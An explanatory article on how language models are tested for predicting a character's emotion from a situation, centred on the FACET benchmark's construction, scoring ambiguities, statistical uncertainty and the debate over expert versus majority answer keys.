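# Can language models infer a character's emotion from the situation? Expert-labelled tests and their limits

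## What is a model asked to do when it predicts a character's emotion?

Emotion prediction means naming the emotion a person probably feels, given a description of the situation that neither states nor shows the feeling. Psychologists give such problems to children and adults. Researchers now also give them to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, as one measure of emotional intelligence. Typically, the model reads a short scene and picks an emotion from a list. The researchers then compare its choice with the expert label, the answer that a panel of specialists has agreed is correct.

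*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes one such scene from FACET, a test of 480 items in English and Chinese. Lucy, who is 18, comes home to study. Her brother Mike, 21, has classmates over and accidentally plays an old home video on a large screen. In it, Lucy is ten, dressed in a bedsheet and putting on a princess show. The classmates are laughing and making comments when Lucy walks in and sees it. The panel labelled her feeling as shame or embarrassment.

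Most adults would reach this answer at once, but it takes several inferences. They have to notice that the audience is Mike's friends, whom Lucy may barely know, rather than the family a ten-year-old would normally perform for. They also have to work out what Lucy knows. She can see the screen and hear the laughter, but she arrives too late to see how the video came on, and only the reader learns that Mike played it by accident. If she suspects he did it on purpose, anger becomes a good answer too. Finally, they have to consider her age, because a performance that probably made her proud at ten looks rather different at 18, in front of 21-year-olds.

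Facts like these are situational cues, and changing one can change the answer. If only her grandmother were on the sofa, Lucy might well laugh along. The scene also contains surface cues, which are words or stock events usually associated with an emotion regardless of the rest of the situation. For example, old home videos are associated with nostalgia, and a laughing crowd with embarrassment.

### Stated, hidden and predicted emotions

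People often use "emotion recognition" to refer to three different tasks, which an invented office incident can illustrate. The first is to recognise an emotion the character states, as when Priya tells a friend, "I'm furious that they gave my desk away." The second is to detect an emotion the character hides, as when Priya tells the new hire, "No, keep the desk, you obviously need it more than I do." The third is to predict the character's emotion from the situation alone, as when Priya comes back from two weeks' leave to find a stranger at her desk and her things in a box, and hasn't yet said anything.

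FACET has 60 items for each task. Even its items on openly expressed emotion take some interpreting. In one, a newcomer to a big city describes colleagues who fall silent when the newcomer walks into the pantry, and speaks of always being an outsider. The label is loneliness, and although the word "lonely" never appears, the narrator is reporting an inner state. In an item on hidden emotion, Mary knows that her husband has been deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. She remarks on how happily he and the ex-girlfriend are talking and asks whether she should leave. Her polite offer is evidence of her emotion once the reader stops taking it at face value, whereas Lucy has said nothing for the reader to interpret.

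*Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis* (Bonard and Cortal, 2024) uses a similar distinction from the linguist Raphael Micheli, between emotion that a speaker labels ("I am happy today"), displays ("Ah! That's great!") or suggests by describing a situation ("She gave me a gift"). Suggested emotion is the closest of the three to emotion prediction, and dictionaries help least with it. For example, the remark that a ship has black sails seems unremarkable until the reader learns that the speaker is Aegeus and that black sails mean his son is dead.

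Some evidence suggests that these are separate skills. *Language and Hidden Emotion Understanding in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Children* reports that children usually start to grasp which situations cause which emotions in their second and third years, but don't grasp until between four and six that the emotion someone shows can differ from the one they feel. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 60% of FACET's items on openly expressed emotion right, but 32% of those on hidden emotion. A good result on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict a good result on the others.

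### How one event gives rise to different emotions

Appraisal theory explains why the audience and Lucy's age matter so much. *Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013) defines appraisal as the process by which a person detects and assesses what their surroundings mean for their well-being, which includes everything they care about, such as needs, attachments and current goals. On this view, the person evaluates an event on a handful of variables and the pattern of evaluations shapes the emotion, so no event has a fixed emotion. Most versions of the theory include the event's relevance to the person's goals, whether it helps or obstructs those goals, who or what caused it, how certain the person is about it, and how much control they have.

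Moors and colleagues mention a woman whose neighbour keeps her awake. She might hear music through the wall at one in the morning, with an exam at nine. If the neighbour is to blame and she could go and knock on his door, she is probably angry. Her goal would be different if the neighbour were a friend who had set off that evening on icy roads and she had been lying awake listening for him. The same music would then bring relief. The cause would be different if the music came from a speaker she had left on in the hallway, and she would be more likely to feel embarrassed. She would lack control if she had the exam and the neighbour was to blame, but he had threatened her the last time she complained. Her anger might then give way to fear, which the psychologist Richard Lazarus linked to events that obstruct a goal and are hard to cope with.

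The same sound in the bedroom can lead to different emotions, depending on how the person appraises it. Moors and colleagues say that the relation between events and emotions is variable, while the relation between appraisals and emotions is stable. A model that has only learned which feelings usually accompany which events has therefore learned an unreliable relation.

The theory applies to Lucy roughly as follows. She presumably wants her brother's friends to see her as an adult, the video obstructs that, Mike caused it, and she cannot make them unsee it. Some of this is guesswork, and the guesses affect which emotion the theory predicts. Moors and colleagues cite research in which Japanese people were more likely to blame themselves for bad outcomes and feel shame, while Americans were more likely to blame others and feel anger. The vignette gives Lucy's age but doesn't say whether she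 tends to blame herself or others.

Appraisal theorists do not promise much precision either. Ellsworth (2013), in *Appraisal Theory*, writes that the theory can lead to the right branch of the emotional tree, "but not to the right twig". FACET lists 62 emotions, and choosing between its separate entries for shame, embarrassment and humiliation seems to require that finer level of precision. Roughly speaking, if cause has three values (oneself, someone else, circumstances) and the other four common variables have two each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 patterns, fewer than the 62 labels. Ellsworth treats the variables as continuous, which allows unlimited patterns, but the reader then has to judge fine differences in certainty and control, which is hard to do from a few sentences about a home video.

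### When the character knows less than the reader

Appraisals belong to the person in the scene, so a reader has to reconstruct them from what that person believes and wants. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states like these to oneself and others theory of mind. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them makes it possible to predict what others will do.

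A reader can often infer a character's emotion by imagining the same events happening to them and reporting how they would feel. This fails when the character doesn't know something the reader knows. *The mysterious emotional life of Little Red Riding Hood* (Harris, de Rosnay and Ronfard, 2014) reviews experiments on such cases. From around the age of four, children understand that someone can approach a situation with a false belief about it. Yet four-year-olds and even five-year-olds say that Little Red Riding Hood is afraid outside the cottage, although she knows nothing about the wolf and expects to find her grandmother. The children seem to base her feelings on what they themselves know, and they make this mistake more often as the story approaches its surprise. *Preschoolers’ cognitive flexibility and emotion understanding* reports a similar difficulty in children aged three to six,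 who did best with emotions that follow from outside causes or wishes and worst with emotions that depend on beliefs.

So a person can work out what someone believes without working out what they feel. This affects how to interpret results for language models, because much of the research on their theory of mind uses false-belief tasks, in which the right answer depends on noticing that a character has the facts wrong. Bonard and Cortal argue that the ability to interpret emotions does not reduce to success on these tasks, and the children's errors support that claim.

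The Lucy scene shows the problem if it stops half a minute early, when the video is already running and Lucy is on the front step looking for her keys. The reader winces, but Lucy is thinking about her studying, so a sensible answer for her emotion would be calmness, or possibly fatigue.

### Emotion understanding as an ability

*The ability model of emotional intelligence* (Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, 2016) divides emotional intelligence into four branches: perceiving emotions, using emotions to facilitate thought, understanding emotions, and managing them in oneself and others. Emotion prediction belongs to the understanding branch, which includes working out how a person might feel in the future or under certain conditions, as well as making sense of mixed emotions. Recognizing stated and hidden feelings belongs mainly to the perceiving branch, which ranges from identifying one's own feelings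 to telling honest expressions from dishonest ones. FACET similarly places prediction under "cognition" and the two recognition tasks under "perception".

In 2025 Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, renamed the second of the four branches of emotional intelligence "Connecting Emotions" and kept the other three. The understanding branch of their revised test for people includes questions about how someone's emotion might change after an event.

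An ability test of emotional intelligence marks answers as right or wrong instead of asking people to rate themselves. Mayer and colleagues insist on this because people are poor judges of their own intelligence, including emotional intelligence, and fall back on self-esteem and wishful thinking. The format is easy to use with language models, whose ratings of their own empathy would be even less informative. But the scores depend heavily on the answer key, which can come from experts, a theory, majority opinion or the person whose emotion is being judged.

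### Who judges, and in what form

The experiencer is the person in the situation who has the emotion. An observer reads or hears about the situation and judges what the experiencer feels. In these tests, an expert is an observer with relevant training whose judgement the test's builders adopt as the correct answer. Lucy is an invented character, so observers and experts can judge what she feels, but nobody can ask her.

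*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events, written by real people who also recorded what they had felt. Five strangers then judged each of 500 accounts from the text alone. They tended to rate the events as more urgent than the writers did. Like the strangers, a language model always has only the text to judge from.

The difficulty of the task also depends on the form of the answer. The narrowest format is one word from a short list, such as the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman studied in facial expressions: anger, fear, surprise, disgust, happiness and sadness. A random guess is right one time in six, and Lucy's case has no good answer because embarrassment is missing. With FACET's list of 62 emotions, a single random guess is right less than 2% of the time. A long list also allows answer keys with several emotions. Of the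 60 prediction items, 47 have one emotion in the key and 13, the mixed-emotion items, have more than one. Even a long list can lack the right word, and Ellsworth points out that someone whose feeling matches none of the words offered will choose an approximation.

Intensity ratings avoid an either-or choice. In CAREBench, people and models rate the strength of positive and negative feeling on seven-point scales, so their ratings could distinguish a mortified Lucy from a mildly flustered one. But some people habitually use the top of a scale and others the bottom, whatever they are judging. Mayer and colleagues moved most of their own test to multiple choice and ranking for this reason when they revised it.

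Free text is the most informative format and the hardest to score. Sun and colleagues had models write how the person experiencing an event would see its relevance, certainty, fit with goals, control and accountability. They scored the texts by similarity to human answers, largely by counting shared words and phrases, so a sound answer in unusual wording can lose marks.

### What a right answer can show

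A high score shows that a model can get, over many scenes, from circumstances to the emotion named in the key. That is a real competence, and a useful one in anything that talks to people about their lives. How the model got there is another matter. Being laughed at goes with embarrassment in any number of stories, and a model that matched those two things and ignored Lucy's age, her brother and the bedsheet would still have found the right emotion. Sun and colleagues conclude from their experiments that scores for predicting emotion labels may overestimate what models understand. (Association is not foreign to people either. Moors and colleagues describe human appraisal itself as running partly on learned associations, so a shortcut is not by itself proof of an inhuman method.)

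Doing well on a test is also different from behaving well. Mayer and colleagues warn that a person's intelligence predicts any single piece of behaviour weakly. FACET shows the same gap in GPT-5, which had the second-best average of nine models on the Chinese questions with fixed answers but came last in the Chinese ratings of emotional conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models, judged those conversations, so the exact ranking deserves some caution.

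The test doesn't measure whether a model feels anything. Lv and colleagues assume that language models lack subjective experience, so they measure observable competence instead. Their scores are not evidence for or against that assumption. The item requires a judgement about Lucy, and "embarrassment" is correct whether or not the reader or model giving that answer feels anything.

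## How is an expert-labelled test of emotion prediction built and scored?

Psychologists and psychotherapists decided the answers in FACET, a test that Lv and colleagues released in May 2026. But language models wrote the first drafts of its items, and one of those models was later tested on them. The emotion prediction scores are based on 60 items and a rule for scoring near misses that takes some effort to reconstruct.

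### From template to test item

The panel had seven members: two senior psychologists with more than 15 years' experience, three psychologists with at least five years of formal training, and two licensed psychotherapists. Five experts first designed a template for each task, drawing on research into emotional intelligence. To keep the items varied, the team drew up a catalogue of 48 situations. Eleven concern family and marriage, ten concern health and the self, and the rest cover school, work, other relationships, and online or community life. The situations include sibling conflict, elder care, job burnout and celebrity worship.

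OpenAI's o3 then drafted a small pilot set from the templates and the catalogue. The experts rewrote these drafts to make them sound more natural, evened out their difficulty, and checked or corrected the answers. The team used the resulting 228 items as examples for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which generated more than 800 further candidates. Over several rounds the experts cut and revised this pool until 480 items remained, 300 of them with fixed answers. (EmoBench, an earlier test, relies on hand-written scenarios, which take more of people's time.)

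Because the experts filtered the scenes, a score doesn't estimate how often a model misreads people in general. They removed implausible and unclear scenes and balanced the emotions, situations and characters. For the items on openly expressed emotion, they kept some confusing details to make the answer harder to find. If they also chose the prediction items to be hard, a model that gets 55% of them right may do much better on everyday situations, such as a man being annoyed after dropping his phone down a drain.

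Lv and colleagues also put each fixed-answer item through double-blind expert review, but they don't say whether the reviewers saw the proposed answer. This matters because seeing an answer could sway a reviewer's judgment. In one scene, Lucy's childhood princess video plays to her brother's classmates. A reviewer shown the answer "embarrassment" would probably agree with it, but might have written "humiliation" if asked to name the emotion without seeing an answer.

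The last check was back-translation, in which a translator puts a translated text back into its original language for comparison with the original. This can catch a scene that has become harsher or more polite in translation, but it is less useful for checking the list of emotions. The team chose its 62 labels partly for their relevance to how Chinese speakers express emotion, and the English list includes "breakdown", "sentiment" and "being moved", which few English speakers would offer unprompted. Seven of the nine models scored higher on prediction in Chinese than in English, perhaps partly because the labels fit English less well.

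### When a test-taker has written the questions

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score on emotion prediction in Chinese and the second-highest in English. It may have had an unfair advantage because it had also drafted the 800 candidates.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this kind of advantage by having seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's score by the average score of all seven, then compared this ratio on the model's own test with the ratio on a test written by people. On average, the ratio was higher on the model's own test by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the language gain were the same on FACET, where the average Chinese prediction score is 48%, it would add just under three percentage points.

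Yuan and colleagues attribute most of that gain to wrong answer keys (67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding). A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, where it is marked correct. The rest of the gain came from models choosing topics they were good at and phrasing questions in a familiar style. FACET's experts checked the keys and rewrote much of the text, which should have removed most of Claude's advantage. On these figures, topic and style together would add less than one point.

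Emotion labels are less clear-cut than sums, however. If Claude proposed "disappointment" for a scene where the experts would have accepted "dejection" just as readily, they would have had no error to correct, and Claude would probably choose "disappointment" again when it took the test. We can't tell how much this affected Claude's score, because Lv and colleagues don't say which of the final items came from Claude or how often the experts changed its answers.

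Scoring the prediction task gives Claude no further advantage, since it only involves comparing labels. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found that the bias grows when the model that writes a test also judges the answers. In their translation tests with three models, Claude Opus 4 ranked about a tenth of a place better on material it had written than on material from the other two. When it also judged the answers, the advantage grew to more than half a place.

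A model that writes the questions doesn't necessarily score well on them either. *PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each person's reply to an argument, identified the emotion in it, and wrote three wrong alternatives. When Gemini later had to predict the emotion without seeing the reply, it was right 37% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not help write the questions, scored 59%.

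### Marking the Lucy item

FACET's list has 62 emotion labels, of which 33 are negative, 15 are positive and 14 are neutral or complex. A lucky guess is even less likely on a mixed-emotion item than on one with a single answer, because the 62 labels form 1,891 pairs.

The key for Lucy's item is "Shame / Embarrassment". These are separate labels on the list, so the slash could mean that either label is accepted or that the model must give both. Lv and colleagues don't say whether this is one of the 13 mixed items. The marks below show how much the score depends on this.

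| Answer | Either label will do | Both needed, half a mark for one | Both needed, no half marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Embarrassment | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Shame and embarrassment | 1, if the model may pick two | 1 | 1 |
| Embarrassment and humiliation | Depends on the rule for extra labels | ½, or 0 if a wrong label cancels it | 0 |
| Humiliation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
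| Boredom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under all of these rules, "humiliation" scores zero, the same as an answer like "boredom" that doesn't fit the scene at all. Yet humiliation fits the audience, the laughter and Lucy's position in the room, and differs from the panel's answer only in which painful social emotion it names. Two models that would be very different to confide in could therefore both score 50%. One might always find the right family of emotions but pick the wrong member half the time, while the other might be exactly right on half the items and far off on the rest.

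Two other papers report the same problem. *Empath* (2026), which tests models on crisis counselling conversations with 37 labels, describes exact-match accuracy as a conservative lower bound because a clinically similar answer counts as an error. It therefore also scores the models on coarser groups of emotions. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) looks at answers that match no label on the list, which are most common when a model has to come up with a fine-grained emotion word itself. Some of these answers are plausible near-synonyms but still count as errors, as "mortified" would in Lucy's case.

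A more generous scoring rule accepts any answer that at least one human judge gave. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), eight models scored between 79% and 93% under this rule on MELD, a collection of labelled dialogue. These scores aren't comparable with FACET's, because the models could read what the speakers said and much of the agreement came from neutral and positive emotions. Still, they give some idea of how high scores can go when a test accepts more than one defensible reading.

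### Three sittings and half marks

Lv and colleagues say they used exact matching and "multi-label scoring" for mixed items. They don't give a rule for partial credit or say how many times they ran each model on the test, but the scores provide some evidence.

FACET's prediction scores are consistent with each model answering the 60 items three times, with half marks available on mixed items. All 18 scores (nine models in two languages) are multiples of 1/360. If each model had answered once and each answer were marked right or wrong, the scores would be multiples of 1/60, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 49.72% in Chinese would mean an impossible 29.83 correct answers. FACET also has two tasks with exactly one right answer per item, on handling social dilemmas and on grading the severity of a crisis, and all 36 of their scores are multiples of 1/180. Three runs of 60 items would produce steps of that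 size, and half marks would reduce them to 1/360.

Three sittings with half marks is the most likely explanation, although a few of the Chinese scores on the emotion recognition tasks don't fit it. Six sittings without half marks would also produce multiples of 1/360, but then about half the scores on the single-answer tasks should fall between the multiples of 1/180, and none do.

A model that earned half marks on each of the 13 mixed items would gain the equivalent of 6.5 correct items, or almost 11 percentage points, without getting any of them fully right. The models' exact-match accuracy may therefore be noticeably lower than their published scores.

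### How the nine models scored

The table gives each model's percentage on emotion prediction and on the two recognition tasks, which use the same 62 labels.

| Model | Prediction, Chinese | Prediction, English | Open emotion, Chinese | Open emotion, English | Hidden emotion, Chinese | Hidden emotion, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 66.9 | 60.3 | 57.6 | 31.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 51.4 | 67.0 | 57.2 | 48.2 | 33.3 |
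| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.7 | 50.3 | 67.3 | 59.7 | 57.2 | 38.3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 41.1 | 48.9 | 53.6 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 30.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 47.5 | 38.3 | 23.3 |
| Grok 4 | 53.1 | 38.6 | 64.2 | 52.8 | 49.8 | 30.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 46.9 | 36.1 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 35.6 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.1 | 33.1 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 39.2 | 24.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47.8 | 32.2 | 61.5 | 46.9 | 51.1 | 25.8 |
| Average | 48.5 | 43.1 | 60.3 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 29.2 |

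The lowest prediction score, DeepSeek R1's 32.2% in English, is about twenty times the roughly 1.6% that random guessing would get on single-emotion items. The models are clearly using information from the scenes, but random guessing is a very weak baseline. A model that recognised only that Lucy's emotion was unpleasant would narrow the options from 62 to 33.

Models scored lower on predicting emotion than on recognising openly expressed emotion in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was Doubao in English, which scored two points higher on prediction. Lv and colleagues call hidden emotion a universal bottleneck, and every model scored lower on it than on open emotion. In Chinese, however, four of the nine models scored higher on hidden emotion than on prediction, and the averages for the two tasks were about the same. In English, the average for hidden emotion was 14 points below the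 average for prediction.

### How much 60 items can settle

If the panel wrote another 60 scenes in the same way, GPT-5 would probably not get exactly 55% again. It might meet more scenes like Lucy's, or fewer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with this by treating a test's questions as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. For a proportion of correct answers p on n questions, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the model's true rate, is

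√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.55 and n = 60, the standard error is 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 points, so the 95% interval is 42% to 68%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this method tends to make error bars too narrow on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The method is least reliable for scores near 0% or 100%. A model that answered all 60 questions correctly would get an interval of zero width, as if it could never make a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 42% to 67% for 33 right answers out of 60. The choice of method makes little difference for a middling score like GPT-5's.

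They also advise treating each part of a larger test separately. Only 60 of FACET's 480 items test prediction, and the other 420 don't make the prediction score more precise.

Running the test several times helps a little because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but every run uses the same 60 scenes. If the model's chance of answering correctly varied evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, as in an example of Miller's, three answers per question would reduce the margin of error from about 13 points to 9, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 7.

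Comparing two models is harder still because both scores are uncertain. If we treat the two margins as independent and ignore the benefit of repeated sittings, two scores around 50% have to differ by 17 or 18 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The widest gap in Chinese is 15.6 points, so no two models differ significantly in that language. In English, 6 of the 36 pairs do: GPT-5 is ahead of GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek, Claude is ahead of Qwen and DeepSeek, and Gemini is ahead of DeepSeek. With 36 comparisons, one or two could reach significance by chance.

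That standard is probably too strict, because all the models answered the same items. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, so that the difficulty of scenes that are hard for both partly cancels out. This requires the individual answers, but Lv and colleagues report only totals. On fairly favourable assumptions (three sittings, evenly spread difficulty, and a correlation of 0.5 between how hard each item is for one model and for the other), a gap of about 11 points would be enough to tell two models apart. The English scores would then fall into two rough groups, with Kimi in between. GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Doubao would be ahead of Grok, GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek, except that Doubao's lead over Grok is slightly too small. In Chinese, Claude and GPT-5 would be ahead of Kimi, Qwen and Doubao, and Grok would be ahead of Qwen and Doubao.

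FACET cannot show whether GPT-5 or Claude is better at emotion prediction by either standard. Claude's lead in Chinese is 1.1 points, which is less than one item is worth.

The same caution applies to comparisons between tasks. GPT-5's five-point drop in English from open emotion to prediction could easily be chance, but the 23-point gap between prediction and hidden emotion is hard to explain that way. Averaging the nine models' scores doesn't remove this uncertainty, because all nine were tested on the same items. If the panel happened to write ten unusually obscure scenes for one task, every model would score lower on it.

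### Prediction and conversation

Other models besides GPT-5 did well on the questions with fixed answers and badly in FACET's ratings of emotional conversation. For prediction alone, the rank correlation with conversation ratings across the nine models is about −0.68 in Chinese and −0.40 in English. With so few models, neither figure is reliably different from zero, so this is too little evidence to conclude that skill at prediction makes a model worse at emotional conversation, but there is no sign of the positive relationship one might expect.

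The conversation ratings use the Elo system from chess. A judge compares two models' replies to the same user, and the winner takes points from the loser. In English, GPT-5 won only 1.4% of its comparisons with Kimi K2, excluding draws, although it scored 12.5 points higher than Kimi on prediction. Lv and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low ratings to its manner. For example, when a woman said her husband had forgotten their anniversary, GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options.

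Lv and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge after comparing several models with three psychological experts on 75 questions. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. GPT-5 had a slightly higher overall kappa than Gemini (0.67 against 0.64). They preferred Gemini because its agreement with the experts was more even across the five aspects of conversation and higher on how natural a reply sounded (0.57 against 0.43).

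The comparisons hid the models' names, but Xu and colleagues note that models can recognise their own writing and tend to score it more favourably. Gemini judged its own replies as well as other models', but even if it favoured them, it finished only third in Chinese and seventh in English.

The instructions to the judge may have mattered more. Under them, Gemini had to reduce the winning margin of an English reply longer than 300 words, and could let one longer than 480 win only if it was much better. Some models may have lost because their replies were too long, regardless of what they had inferred about the user. The averages also hide large differences between skills. In English, GPT-5 ranked last of the nine models for naturalness but second for helping users regulate their emotions. Its poor overall rating is therefore weak evidence that it failed to infer how users felt.

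### Newer models and human comparisons

All nine models date from 2025, so FACET's scores may be a poor guide to what current ones can do. The scores are hard to interpret even for those nine, because Lv and colleagues don't report how people score on the prediction items or how often the experts agreed before settling on the answers. Their kappa figures concern only the conversation judge. GPT-5's 55% would be impressive if seven other psychologists averaged 60% on these items, but poor if they averaged 95%.

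Two tests from autumn 2026 include somewhat newer models and report human scores, though neither has an answer key from a panel of experts. In PerSo, the Reddit test, three computer science students answered 40 of the emotion questions. They averaged 60%, and the best got 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 59% on the full set of 400. Zamani and colleagues conclude that the best person is still ahead, but with only 40 questions that person's score has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the gap could well be due to chance. Every model scored lowest on emotion, well below its scores for predicting what the person would believe or intend.

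*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) describes CHIARO, a test of 1,000 short scenes in which one event leaves one person feeling good and another feeling bad. In one scene, Maya opens an early acceptance email and reaches for her phone to call her mother, while Jordan, who thought they were applying as a pair, confronts her. GPT-5.2 wrote the scenes and was barred from using about seventy words and phrases that could reveal how someone feels, from "happy" to "slumped shoulders". Two fluent English speakers then chose a label for each person and discussed their disagreements.

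CHIARO avoids some of FACET's trouble with near misses by using only ten labels. Bommana and colleagues started with a longer list and kept one emotion from each group of similar ones, such as anger and annoyance, because they thought people couldn't label the full list reliably. GPT-5.5 did best of the seven language models they tested, scoring 67.3 on macro-F1, a measure that gives every emotion equal weight and falls when a model misses or overuses one. Its accuracy was about 60% for the positive emotions and 77% for the negative ones, while the two annotators had initially agreed on 84% and 88%, respectively.

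GPT-5.5 did well on embarrassment, the emotion in Lucy's scene, and identified 95% of the cases. Its main problem was relief, which it chose for about 500 of the 1,000 people with a positive emotion, while the annotators chose it for only 221. It often answered "relief" where they had put joy or gratitude. The rules for writing the scenes help explain this mistake, because a gratitude scene needs someone who helps and a relief scene needs a threat that doesn't come to pass. If a stranger grabs a pushchair just before it rolls into the road, the child's father has reason to feel both emotions, but the answer key allows only one.

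## What makes one emotion the correct answer?

Test builders have used four sources to decide answers such as whether the father with the runaway pushchair counts as grateful or relieved. Experts have studied emotions more closely than most people. The general public has everyday experience of them, and individual quirks average out in a large group. A theory can supply a reason for each answer, which others can check. The person in the situation is the only one who felt the emotion.

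A theory, a poll and the person's own report can give different answers. In one question from the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU), a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace. The options for Alfonso's emotion are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness, and the correct answer, which is based on a theory, is relief. People answering a poll might favour joy. Alfonso himself might report regret if he had just spent a year learning how to handle the supervisor.

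### Marking by popularity

The best-known test to use expert and majority keys is the Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), whose original version has 141 questions. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* (Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues, 2024) includes one of these questions in translation. Maria is ashamed and begins to feel worthless, and the test-taker must choose what she felt next: oppressed, depressed, ashamed, shy or frustrated.

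The original MSCEIT scores each answer by the proportion of a reference group that chose it, so no answer is simply right. If 55% of the public chose "depressed" for Maria and 25% chose "ashamed", those answers would score 0.55 and 0.25 on the majority key. If 14 of 21 experts chose "depressed" and five chose "ashamed", the same answers would score 0.67 and 0.24 on the expert key.

The 21 experts were all members of the International Society for Research on Emotion, and each answered alone. In *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (2001), Mayer, Salovey and colleagues scored more than 2,000 people with both answer keys. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

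That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a panel of 21 randomly chosen members of the public, with no expertise, would also produce scores close to the public's. If 60% of the public favour an answer, support for it in such a panel will typically be between 49% and 71%, since the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/21), or about 0.11. Deviations of that size largely cancel out over 141 questions.

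*Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2003) provides better evidence of expertise. Its 21 experts chose many of the same answers as 2,112 members of the public, but they agreed with one another more, particularly where research gives clearer answers, as it does for faces. Twenty-one people chosen at random would have been about as divided as the public. Still, experts can agree because they have read the same textbooks, and those textbooks may be wrong.

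### Can most people be wrong about an emotion?

The psychologists Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews objected to this kind of scoring in 2001, after examining the MSCEIT's predecessor. Two of that test's authors had served as its experts. When the three psychologists extracted an overall ability factor under each scoring key, the two factors correlated at only 0.26. They concluded that such tests may have no objective answers and may measure conformity. They pointed out that an artist who finds an original way to express an emotion might be emotionally intelligent precisely because of not conforming.

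Suppose a test uses popularity scoring, and 80% of people take a tense, polite smile for a happy one while 20% notice the tension. Those who notice it score 0.20 and the others score 0.80, even though the minority is right. Nobody can outscore a person who always picks the most popular answer, so this method cannot identify anyone who notices more than the majority. Zeidner and others also found that the MSCEIT measured people of low ability fairly precisely and people of high ability less so, as one would expect from such scoring.

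Mayer and colleagues replied first that the low correlation came from an experimental test with a rudimentary expert key, and partly from the statistical method. In the critics' own data, the correlation was 0.48 for scores on the whole test, close to zero for perceiving emotions, and between 0.43 and 0.78 for the other three branches. A larger panel and a better test had since raised the correlation to 0.98.

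Their second argument was that experts on emotion refine a skill the public already has, though they may be more precise about which smiles are false. Many people believe that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, and physicists can show that this is mistaken because how objects fall doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Emotional information, by contrast, concerns how people relate to one another, and experts learn it largely by studying people.

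Mayer and colleagues offered a possible exception. In their example, Billy beats up Bobby. Most people would probably say that Billy was unhappy with himself, although some research suggests that bullies tend to think highly of themselves. They thought emotion researchers would hesitate to overrule the public, partly because psychological findings are so often reversed. That is a fair reason for caution, but it also means that the public could be wrong and nobody could correct the answer key.

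They also denied that agreement means conformity. People who understand a paragraph in a reading test arrive at the same meaning, and nobody calls them conformist. A novelist who wants to create a new feeling in readers has to know how they normally react. They added that even standard intelligence tests rely on judgement, since a team has to decide how many points each definition in a vocabulary test deserves.

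The comparison with vocabulary helps them only up to a point, because how most people use the word "relief" affects what it means but not whether Alfonso feels it. Most people could be wrong about his feelings, just as they could be wrong about the smile. Popular opinion is evidence of what he feels, and often good evidence, but it doesn't make the answer true.

A rejoinder, *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast* (2001), accepted that the keys now agreed better but argued that scoring was still a problem, partly because norms of social behaviour differ between groups. Mayer and colleagues had left open whether their keys would hold outside Western societies. Because Japanese people and Americans differ in shame and anger, majorities in Osaka and Ohio could produce different keys for the same scene, each a reasonable guide to its own population but a poor one to the other.

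Vzorin and colleagues note that most ability tests of emotional intelligence take their correct answers from the average answers of human participants. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are well placed to guess what most people would say. If the correct answer is the one most people give, a model can get a perfect score just by predicting that answer.

### From voting to discussion

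By 2025, Mayer and colleagues had replaced popularity scoring with "veridical scoring" for the revised test, MSCEIT 2. Roberts and his co-authors had suggested this approach in 2001. Eight psychologists from North America, Europe, Asia and Australia received scoring manuals of 12 to 22 pages that summarised the relevant research. They gave each possible answer either zero or two points, or one point on some questions. They then discussed their disagreements, and four of them met in person to finish the scoring.

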